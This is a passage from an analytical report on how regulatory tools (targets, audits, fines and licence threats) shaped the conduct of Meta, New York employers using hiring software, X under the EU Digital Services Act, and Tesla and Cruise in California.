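| Credit or employment | No | 55–60% |
| Housing | Yes | 43–44% |

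By the midpoints of these ranges, the housing label moved the share by about 19 points and the voluntary labels by about 5. Under the credit and employment labels, variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing. Meta had announced that the same system covered all three categories, so anyone relying on the announcement would have concluded that job ads were getting the same correction as housing ads.

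Of the AI cases so far, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two pressures. A difference in engineering effort is unlikely to explain the result, because Meta had already built the VRS and was running it on housing ads. Applying it just as strongly to job ads should have required little extra work.

The test is very small, however, with one ad run three times per category, each time for one day on a $20 budget. The ad was for a hair product, not a job or a loan, and Meta's software may treat a mislabelled ad oddly, although this applies to the housing label as well. The researchers could measure only the outcome, so they cannot tell whether Meta deliberately set looser limits for credit and employment or put less work into them. Someone should repeat the test with multiple real job ads before anyone relies heavily on the exact figures.

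Meta also faced legal risk when it ran job and credit ads, because discrimination in hiring and lending is illegal too. It extended the system after the government had sued it over housing, and may have hoped to head off similar cases. The difference between the labels is therefore best read as the effect of a measurable target that a court could enforce, compared with general legal risk and a public promise. On this evidence, the target accounted for most of the correction.

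### Meeting the targets without much benefit

A company with a numerical target has a reason to meet it, whether or not doing so helps the people it was meant to help. Imana and colleagues identify three ways the settlement allowed Meta to meet its targets without necessarily helping those people.

The formula counts impressions rather than people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman. The variance is zero, so the ad's delivery looks perfectly fair even though it reached 100 times as many men as women.

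The targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them while leaving the largest ads uncorrected. To estimate how much this might matter, the researchers used nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, whose size Meta publishes, as a stand-in for housing ads. The 81% target for race lets Meta miss the limit on 19% of ads. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with 19% if they were a random selection.

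There is no evidence that Meta has done this. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since coverage was higher on all four measures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that includes smaller ads. But the figures don't show coverage separately for very large ads, such as those with a million impressions. Guidehouse could have checked these ads because it received the number of impressions for each ad, and Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer do so.

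Finally, Meta could level down, which means making the groups equal by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that was doing better. The targets allow this because they don't prevent the total from falling. It happened in the test. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad when the VRS was on.

The formula has another weakness when a group is small. Suppose Black users make up 9% of an ad's eligible audience and the ad reaches none of them. The other groups' combined share rises by 9 points, so V = ½ × (9 + 9) = 9%, and the ad meets the 10% limit despite excluding the whole group. It would fail the 5% limit, but Meta was allowed to exceed that limit for race on 39% of the larger ads.

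The settlement's VRS reaches the third grade of evidence described in the first section, because independent researchers measured the product and found that it had changed. But nobody has shown that more Black families found homes, and the correction reduced the number of people who saw each ad for a fixed budget.

### The end of supervision in June 2026

The court's oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, does not show whether Meta met its targets to the end or has kept the system running since. The latest review listed there is from October 2024, and Guidehouse revised it that December.

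If the oversight lapsed on schedule, the law against housing discrimination still applies to Meta, but the government can no longer go back to the same judge when coverage falls below a target. It would have to investigate and sue again, which took years last time. Meta might keep the VRS at full strength, since it has already paid to build it. But the credit and employment ads suggest that it might instead keep the system running and have it do less.

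Finding out would be cheap, since the 36 pairs of ads had a total budget of $1,440, or $20 an ad. A regulator, a housing charity or a newspaper could run them again at any time without asking Meta for anything.

### The August 2026 judgment over harms to minors

Two months after that date, Meta accepted a much larger court order on another subject. In the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed on 26 August, the company and 29 states asked a federal court in California to close a case about children and teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The states had alleged that Meta designed the platforms to keep young users on them, misled the public about the dangers and collected data from children under 13 in violation of a federal privacy law. Meta disputed the claims. The states relied largely on Meta's own research and messages, which they had obtained through the lawsuit.

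Reports differ on how many states the settlement covers. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) gives 27, while Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives 47. The motion lists 29 states as plaintiffs in the federal case. The wider settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). That total of 51 matches the number of attorneys general given in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

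Meta will pay at most $17.1 billion. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, explains that Meta will hold back about $5.3 billion of this unless Google and TikTok adopt similar limits and pay similar amounts. About $12 billion therefore does not depend on what its rivals do.

Meta settled in the second week of a trial in which four states sought roughly $200 billion. The states were unlikely to win the full amount, but even a one-in-ten chance of losing that much would be an expected loss of $20 billion, more than the whole settlement. In 2022, by contrast, the law capped the housing penalty at $115,054.

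For users under 18, Meta must set a two-hour daily limit across both platforms, block access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default, silence notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes. EPIC, a privacy organisation that supported the states in court, argues in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that many of these terms overlap with features Meta already claimed to offer. In EPIC's view, much of the settlement makes Meta keep promises it had already made, which has some value.

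A voluntary safety feature can do very little if few people turn it on. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* reports that, according to internal Meta data, fewer than 2% of users had adopted some of the company's safety tools and fewer than 1% of young American users were under parental supervision on the platforms. The judgment requires several protections to be on by default, but teenagers or parents still have to select others, including a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts.

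An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that the auditor will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general, and that New Mexico failed to get comparable powers in a separate court order against Meta earlier that month. The auditor's role looks stronger than Guidehouse's in one important respect, because the auditor will set or approve the methods and measures, whereas Guidehouse had to apply a formula that Meta and the government had already agreed on. If the auditor saw that Meta could meet a measure with little benefit, it could presumably change the measure.

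The court is unlikely to catch such a problem itself. Under the legal test set out in the motion, a judge must decide whether the terms of a consent judgment are fair, reasonable and lawful, but does not have to decide whether they will work. The judge in this case approved the judgment on the day the parties filed it.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that the auditor's access and independence remain unsettled, and that the public will see only non-confidential summaries of the audits. That would be less disclosure than in the housing case. Imana and colleagues could identify what the reviewer had missed there because Guidehouse's published reports showed exactly what data Meta handed over and how it calculated variance. Outside researchers would find it much harder to do the same for the limits on teenagers using only summaries.

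## Two laws that already require audits: New York City and the European Union

Meta's housing targets applied only to Meta and followed a lawsuit. Two laws require audits from whole classes of companies, whether or not anyone has accused them of wrongdoing. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers commission a yearly bias audit of the software that helps them choose job applicants, and publish the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the Act. The laws differ most in what a company must do after a bad result. Under Local Law 144, an employer only has to publish it, while the DSA requires a platform to respond in writing to its auditor's recommendations.

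### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City passed its law in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score or rank applicants. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

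The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and divides it by the selection rate of the most successful group. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. An invented example with 400 applicants shows why the combination matters:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
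|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White men | 100 | 44 | 44% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |

Overall, 47% of men and 43% of women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.91. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 47% and 43%, which gives the same ratio. How badly the tool treats Black women is visible only when applicants are grouped by both race and sex.

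American regulators and employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such minimum. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.72, or even 0.2, can post the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against hiring discrimination still apply, but the city department that enforces Local Law 144 does not enforce the federal ones.

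The penalties, for failing to audit, publish or notify, run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert, so nobody knows exactly what breaking it would cost. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for 365 days.

Another problem with the law's design is that it places no duties on software vendors. Most employers lease their tools from these vendors, who train and maintain the models. An employer that dislikes its audit results can complain to the vendor or drop the tool, but usually cannot repair it. Gender Shades, by contrast, named the companies that had built the software.

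### 18 audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for audits the way a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on two job sites. *Null Compliance* confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

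The study can't show whether the other 95% were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score.

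An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers not to post. The public can't tell which is true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". They wrote to the employers to check for anything the students had missed. Of the 26 that responded, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

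In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. The tools may be less fair than this suggests. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall short of the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two groups but removed it before the students began their search, and it didn't answer when the researchers asked about it.

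The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results, though none of this proves that they do. An employer with a bad audit may be safer breaking Local Law 144 than obeying it, because posting a ratio of 0.72 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and losing such a case can cost far more than the city's penalties.

The published reports are also incomplete. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Employers omitted about a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous applicants.

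Publishing an audit in this way creates little reputational pressure, because few people will see it. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit, and often found neither. Some employers put the documents in a website footer or among the careers FAQs, and the city keeps no central register. By contrast, the New York Times reported the Gender Shades results, which compared three rival companies. A table of ratios at the bottom of one employer's website is unlikely to deter many applicants.

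Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected all the audits they could find as of early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. The *Null Compliance* team had found 19 reports a month after the law took effect, so the number roughly doubled in fifteen months, if the two counts are comparable. Gerchick et al. found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some of the others may not need an audit, but again outsiders cannot tell which.

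The law did change some behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, although nobody was enforcing the law. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. If the tool was biased, dropping it partly fixes the problem, but the human recruiters who replace it may be biased too, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit them.

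### The State Comptroller's check on the city

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review concluded that the department had no effective system for enforcing the law. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) identifies the review as Audit Report 2024-N-6.

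The strongest evidence for that conclusion comes from 32 companies that both bodies checked. The department found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting.

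These were potential violations, not proven ones, and a single company may account for several. But the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so they were among the few employers that had visibly tried to comply. The comparison therefore leaves out the more worrying group, employers that used a covered tool and published no audit.

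The department mostly waited for complaints, and very few arrived. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. Even if every call had gone through, the department would probably not have received many complaints, because applicants who hear nothing back seldom know whether software was involved or whether the law covers it.

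*Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law did allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because an agency that doesn't look for violations will not have much evidence of them.

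In the decision rule from the first section, p was close to zero. If the city had caught one violation in 17 and then imposed the maximum penalty for a full year, the expected penalty would have been $547,500 ÷ 17, or about $32,000. The real figure was surely much lower, because the department rarely acted, and the Comptroller found that it did not follow up to make sure companies had fixed the faults.

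The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, improve its training and record-keeping, and use the city's technology office more when reviewing audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had already found.

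Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026 and has been much more aggressive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a bigger budget and more staff, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

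The city does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144, and in August 2026 Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement as quiet. The city has recovered money under other laws. The City of New York's *Mayor Mamdani Secures $9.3 Million for Workers* lists settlements worth more than $1.8 million for fast food and retail workers under the Fair Workweek Law, and another $5 million from delivery app companies. These settlements suggest that the department can collect money from employers when it pursues them, so the weakness of Local Law 144 probably has a lot to do with priorities and with how hard it is to tell who the law covers.

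### The duty to answer in Article 37

The Digital Services Act makes it clear which companies must be audited. Its audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each of them by name, so a company like TikTok can't quietly decide that the Act doesn't apply to it.

Article 37 of the Act then sets out a sequence:

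1. At least once a year, the company hires and pays an independent auditor to check whether it is meeting its obligations.
2. The auditor gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.
3. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable for them.
4. Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the company adopts an "audit implementation report" that says what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

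The company must also publish both reports, so outsiders can compare the recommendations with the answers. But a company that refuses a recommendation and explains why has met its duty to reply. An auditor's negative opinion doesn't establish that a company broke the Act, so the Commission must establish the breach itself before it can impose a fine.

The maximum fine is 6% of a company's global annual turnover, or €600 million on a turnover of €10 billion. Auditors use the threat of both publicity and a fine to sell their services. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page for prospective clients, first warns that customers, competitors and the media will see any failings, and then mentions the fine.

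### The first audits and X's refusal

Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the biggest accountancy firms, carried out 17 of those audits. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) examined how all 19 reports covered systemic risks, meaning the harm a platform might do to things like public health, elections and fundamental rights. The Act requires platforms to assess these risks and reduce them.

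Albert found that the auditors mostly checked paperwork. They asked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to some countermeasure, and they usually gave a positive opinion, sometimes with comments. For example, a platform must assess risks before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but they did not say that any particular feature had launched without a required assessment.

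The implementation reports contain enough information to count how many recommendations companies accept. But a high acceptance rate could mean only that auditors asked for very little, since a company loses almost nothing by agreeing to write a clearer policy. The count would be a more informative way to judge the Act if it separated recommendations to change a document from recommendations to change the product.

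Auditors also gave no opinion on some obligations that the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes the three firms advised its members that they should often do this, and as a result AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no opinion on their handling of systemic risks. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The group's argument has some force, but an auditor could give an opinion on the evidence it has and say what might change that opinion. As things stand, an investigation removes a second check on the obligations where the Commission suspects a problem.

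The exception was X, formerly Twitter, whose auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions even though the Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Some of those opinions were negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data but failed to produce it. FTI also criticised X for counting its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard. FTI thought X should also have considered whether the policy added to the risk.

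X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these obligations. In its implementation report, X said that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the obligations was uncertain, and that FTI's view might conflict with the Commission's. Albert considers this a weak excuse for ignoring the findings altogether, which seems right, since whether a risk assessment is missing doesn't depend on how the Commission interprets the law.

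For its second audit, X replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the industry group, and BDO gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation. The Act allows a change of auditor, and some other EU rules require one, because an auditor that stays too long can become too close to its client. But of the 19 providers, only X and AliExpress changed. When the audited company picks and pays the auditor, it can respond to a bad opinion by hiring someone less likely to give one. As of December 2025, the Commission had not decided whether X's handling of systemic risks broke the Act, so X had not been fined for its refusal.

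### X's blue checkmark, from inquiry to product change

The Commission's case on another part of X's service went further. Twitter used to put a blue checkmark beside the names of well-known people and organisations it had verified. In April 2023 the company began removing these checkmarks, and it now gives the badge to people who pay for a subscription, without checking their identity. The badge looked the same as before, so a user could easily mistake a scammer's account for a genuine one.

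In July 2024 the Commission told X its preliminary view that the checkmark deceived users. It also objected to X's public archive of advertisements and to the barriers X had set up for researchers who wanted data. The Commission reached this view by analysing internal company documents, interviewing experts and working with national agencies, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X's verified accounts 'deceive users'* (2024). FTI's audit is dated August 2024, so it can't have prompted the Commission's case on the checkmark.

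In June 2025, before any penalty, X made a first change by showing users a prominent disclaimer about the checkmark. BetaNews' *Elon Musk tries to avoid EU wrath* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that X was trying to satisfy the EU's regulators. Like Character.AI's age checks, the disclaimer was a response to the likely outcome of a legal case, but it was not enough for the Commission.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over the checkmark, the archive and researchers' access. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Act (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 to deal with the other two breaches (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*).

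According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, X's owner Elon Musk at first responded by calling for the abolition of the EU, and its head of product announced that X had banned the EU's advertising account. But by 12 March 2026, X had sent the Commission its proposed remedies for the checkmark, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). X has since stopped calling the accounts "verified" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and now calls them "Premium".

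The reason X changed its product is unusually clear. On its help page, X tells European users that the change comes from the Commission's decision and that it is otherwise "business as usual". X has an interest in blaming the Commission for a change it dislikes, but it made the change after the decision and only where the Act applies, which supports its explanation.

The repair is also small. The badge remains, and X still gives subscribers' replies more prominence. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue that X should change how its algorithm treats the checkmark as well as explain it better. On the scale from the first section, the new label is a changed product without an outside retest. Someone could easily retest it by asking a sample of European users what they think the badge means and comparing their answers with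 those of users elsewhere.

X has promised more on the other two breaches, in an action plan that the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the plan, under which X will make its advertising archive faster and easier to search, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and remove the terms that forbid them to collect such data automatically. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes. It must then submit an independent audit of them and implement any recommendations in full.

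The Commission consulted the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the EU's national regulators, and the Board judged the audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points. X is challenging the December decision in court, and in September 2026 the US government backed X, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). If X wins, it may go back to calling the accounts verified.

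The Commission's own inquiries clearly drove this case, and the audits played at most a minor part. Albert points out that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings, although an audit can add to the background. The Commission could use X's internal documents, and X could not replace the Commission as it had replaced FTI.

X's two responses are also useful to compare because the company and the law are the same. X rejected an auditor's findings on systemic risk when it only had to explain itself, but changed its product after the Commission found a breach and set a deadline. The €120 million fine can't fully explain the change, since the Commission had already imposed it. The prospect of further penalties for ignoring the decision probably mattered more.

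The comparison is imperfect because the rules on systemic risk are much vaguer than the ban on deceptive design, and replacing one word with another takes almost no effort. But giving researchers free data is a bigger concession, and X agreed to that too after the Commission ruled.

### What a duty to reply adds

Without inspections, a duty to publish audits works best on companies that have little to hide. In New York, a company with good ratios can post them at little risk, while one with bad ratios has a reason to stay silent and little chance of being caught. The published audits may therefore give the public a more favorable view of hiring software than it would have had without the law. New York did get some audits that would not otherwise exist, and a few employers became more cautious, but there is no evidence that hiring became fairer.

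Because the EU law requires companies to reply to their audits, anyone can read that X rejected its auditor's recommendations and why, whereas nobody can tell which New York employers are withholding a bad audit. Public reports from a known list of companies also make comparisons possible. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), for example, covers the reports on 21 platforms and two search engines, though KPMG sells these audits itself. But the duty to reply did not make X fix anything, and its written refusal seems to have hurt it very little. A refusal is useful mainly if a regulator treats it as a reason to investigate.

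New York could adopt part of this at little cost by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement that either links to its audit or says that it uses no tool the law covers, with a penalty for false statements. The department would then have a list to inspect, and randomly checking a few dozen employers would give it a much better estimate of non-compliance than complaints will.

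That would still leave employers with a reason to fear their own results. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 takes a different approach. Cunningham and Witt explain that it drops the audit requirement and only requires employers to tell applicants and employees about the tools, but lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination. An employer that tests its tool and fixes what it finds might then be better off in court than one that never tested, while an employer that finds a bad ratio and does nothing might be worse off. This is roughly the incentive to act on results that New York's law lacks.

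## Permission to operate: driverless cars and the 2026 holds on AI models

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later, and X did business in Europe the whole time. With most fines, the company keeps earning while the authority gathers evidence and argues its case, so a company whose fault is expensive to fix often gains from delay. If the authority suspends a licence instead, the company earns nothing from the licensed business until it satisfies the authority, so each day of delay costs the company money while costing the authority very little.

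The company in the first section would not make a $10 million repair to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine. If the authority instead suspends a licence that brings in $1 million of profit a day, the company loses as much in ten days as the repair would have cost, and it loses another $1 million each day after that until it makes the repair. In the simple rule, F is then the daily profit multiplied by the number of days the company takes to make the repair. The authority therefore doesn't have to guess in advance how large a penalty would be enough.

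A suspension works only once it is in force. While an authority is only threatening one, the company keeps selling and benefits from delay as much as it would under a fine. In California, Tesla sold cars throughout a licence case that lasted more than four years, whereas the robotaxi company Cruise lost its driverless permits 22 days after a crash.

### Recommendations that Tesla could ignore

Tesla's Autopilot kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver had to keep watching the road. In 2016 a driver using it in Williston, Florida, died when his car hit a lorry. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip, and according to the NTSB, the car detected his hands turning the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

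The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, can make recommendations but has no regulatory authority. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla stop Autopilot from running in conditions it was not designed for and find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention. A later letter quoted in Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* gives the date as 28 September. The NTSB gave five other carmakers the same advice.

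The other five, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, replied by explaining their technology and their efforts to reduce misuse, according to the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports. Most recipients reply within 90 days, but as of February 2020 Tesla had not formally corresponded with the officials who track the recommendations, according to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal.

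After the Florida crash, Tesla did shorten the time before Autopilot warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, and it later said it had made the warnings more frequent. But Autopilot still judged attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, which the NTSB considered inadequate. In March 2018 another driver died in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered his car into a barrier at about 71 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and the car's ineffective monitoring contributed to the crash.

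In 2020 the NTSB downgraded Tesla's status on both recommendations to "unacceptable response", according to the workplace safety magazine ISHN. Consumer Reports called for industry-wide safeguards and forceful action from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reports that Tesla had still not responded to the recommendations after four years, when the NTSB's chair wrote to its chief executive, Elon Musk, in October 2021. In March 2026 the NTSB still rated one of the six carmakers' responses on driver monitoring as unacceptable. It did not name the company in that passage, but given the 2020 rating it is almost certainly Tesla.

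Recommendations can have some effect. Five of six carmakers engaged with the NTSB's recommendations, and Ford, which was not among the recipients, later built a system that used a camera to watch the driver's eyes and allowed hands-free driving only on approved roads. The NTSB credits Ford with addressing what it had recommended to others. But it also found that Ford's camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. A driver was probably looking at a phone this way before a 2024 crash in Philadelphia that killed two people.

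Like Tesla, federal regulators have ignored the NTSB. In 2017 the board asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to make carmakers record what their automated systems were doing before a crash, but NHTSA dropped its latest plan for such a rule in 2025. So recommendations seem to work on organisations already inclined to listen, and the NTSB has few ways to make the rest act.

NHTSA had more power than the NTSB because it can make a carmaker recall vehicles. It opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In 2023 Tesla recalled 2 million cars after NHTSA determined that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. The NTSB had described a similar fault six years earlier, so this is the fairest comparison between legal enforcement and public naming. The recall was a software update, and in December 2025 NHTSA was still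 investigating whether it worked, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*.

### California's case against Tesla's licences

In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began investigating how Tesla described the technology. A company needs one state licence to make cars in California and another to sell them, and it can lose both for misleading advertising. At the time, Tesla's website advertised "Autopilot" and a more advanced package, "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Neither product could drive a car without supervision.

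The DMV dates its accusations to November 2023, but Transport Topics describes that filing as an amended complaint, so the formal case began earlier. Tesla argued that the advertising was free speech, that the DMV had ignored its warnings to drivers, and that no customer had complained. Its further defence, that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, also shows how long Tesla had used them without any state action.

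After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV and proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. She wrote that the name Autopilot "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*, 2026). On 16 December the DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or have its sales licence suspended (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

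The DMV announced on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had complied by dropping the word from its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

| Pressure on Tesla | Start | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB recommendations | September 2017 | No reply by October 2021 | More than 4 years |
| NHTSA investigation, with recall powers | August 2021 | Recall of 2 million cars in 2023 | About 2 years |
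| DMV investigation and accusations | 2021 | "Full Self-Driving Capability" becomes "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after November 2023 | At least 2 years |
| DMV decision with a deadline | December 2025 | "Autopilot" gone from California marketing by February 2026 | About 2 months |

Refusing had become far more expensive for Tesla than obeying, since changing a word on a website costs almost nothing. Tesla registered about 135,000 new cars in California in the first nine months of 2025, or 15,000 a month. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, a 30-day suspension would have interrupted about $600 million of sales. The true loss would have been smaller, because some buyers would have waited and bought later.

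The two months in the last row are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company would make an expensive repair under a licence threat. They also followed more than four years in which Tesla could use the name and sell cars, and the DMV got its result only after the hearing was over and a date was set.

### A new name and a changed product

The DMV's order dealt only with marketing, so Tesla could have complied by renaming Autopilot without changing the cars. It went further and stopped offering Autopilot in the United States and Canada in January 2026. According to Edmunds, a car-buying guide, new Teslas now come with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, but not with lane steering. Buyers who want lane steering have to subscribe to Full Self-Driving for $99 a month. Carscoops reports that existing owners keep what they bought.

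This changed the product, but it is hard to call it a repair. Electrek points out that Tesla ended one-off sales of Full Self-Driving, previously $8,000, at the same time as the DMV's deadline, and argues that the company used the order to move customers to a subscription. Lane steering remains in older cars, and Tesla still sells it for new ones under another name. The order did not require Tesla to fix the faults the NTSB had found, which were inadequate driver monitoring and a lack of limits on where the system could run.

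The change could improve or reduce safety. Fewer new cars will steer themselves, but buyers who subscribe will get a system that does more of the driving. Research cited by the NTSB found that drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks when using a carmaker's later systems, which steered for longer, than when using its earlier ones.

Nobody appears to have tested whether buyers now understand the technology better. The NTSB cites a survey in which 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their driver-assistance systems as fully self-driving. An easy test would be to repeat that survey with people who bought a Tesla before February 2026 and people who bought one after, to see whether the new wording made a difference.

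The change may also be temporary. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla has asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order. As with X's checkmark, the company changed its wording while still disputing that it had done anything wrong.

### Cruise and the missing manoeuvre

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was one of two companies with permission to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her. The car detected a collision and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

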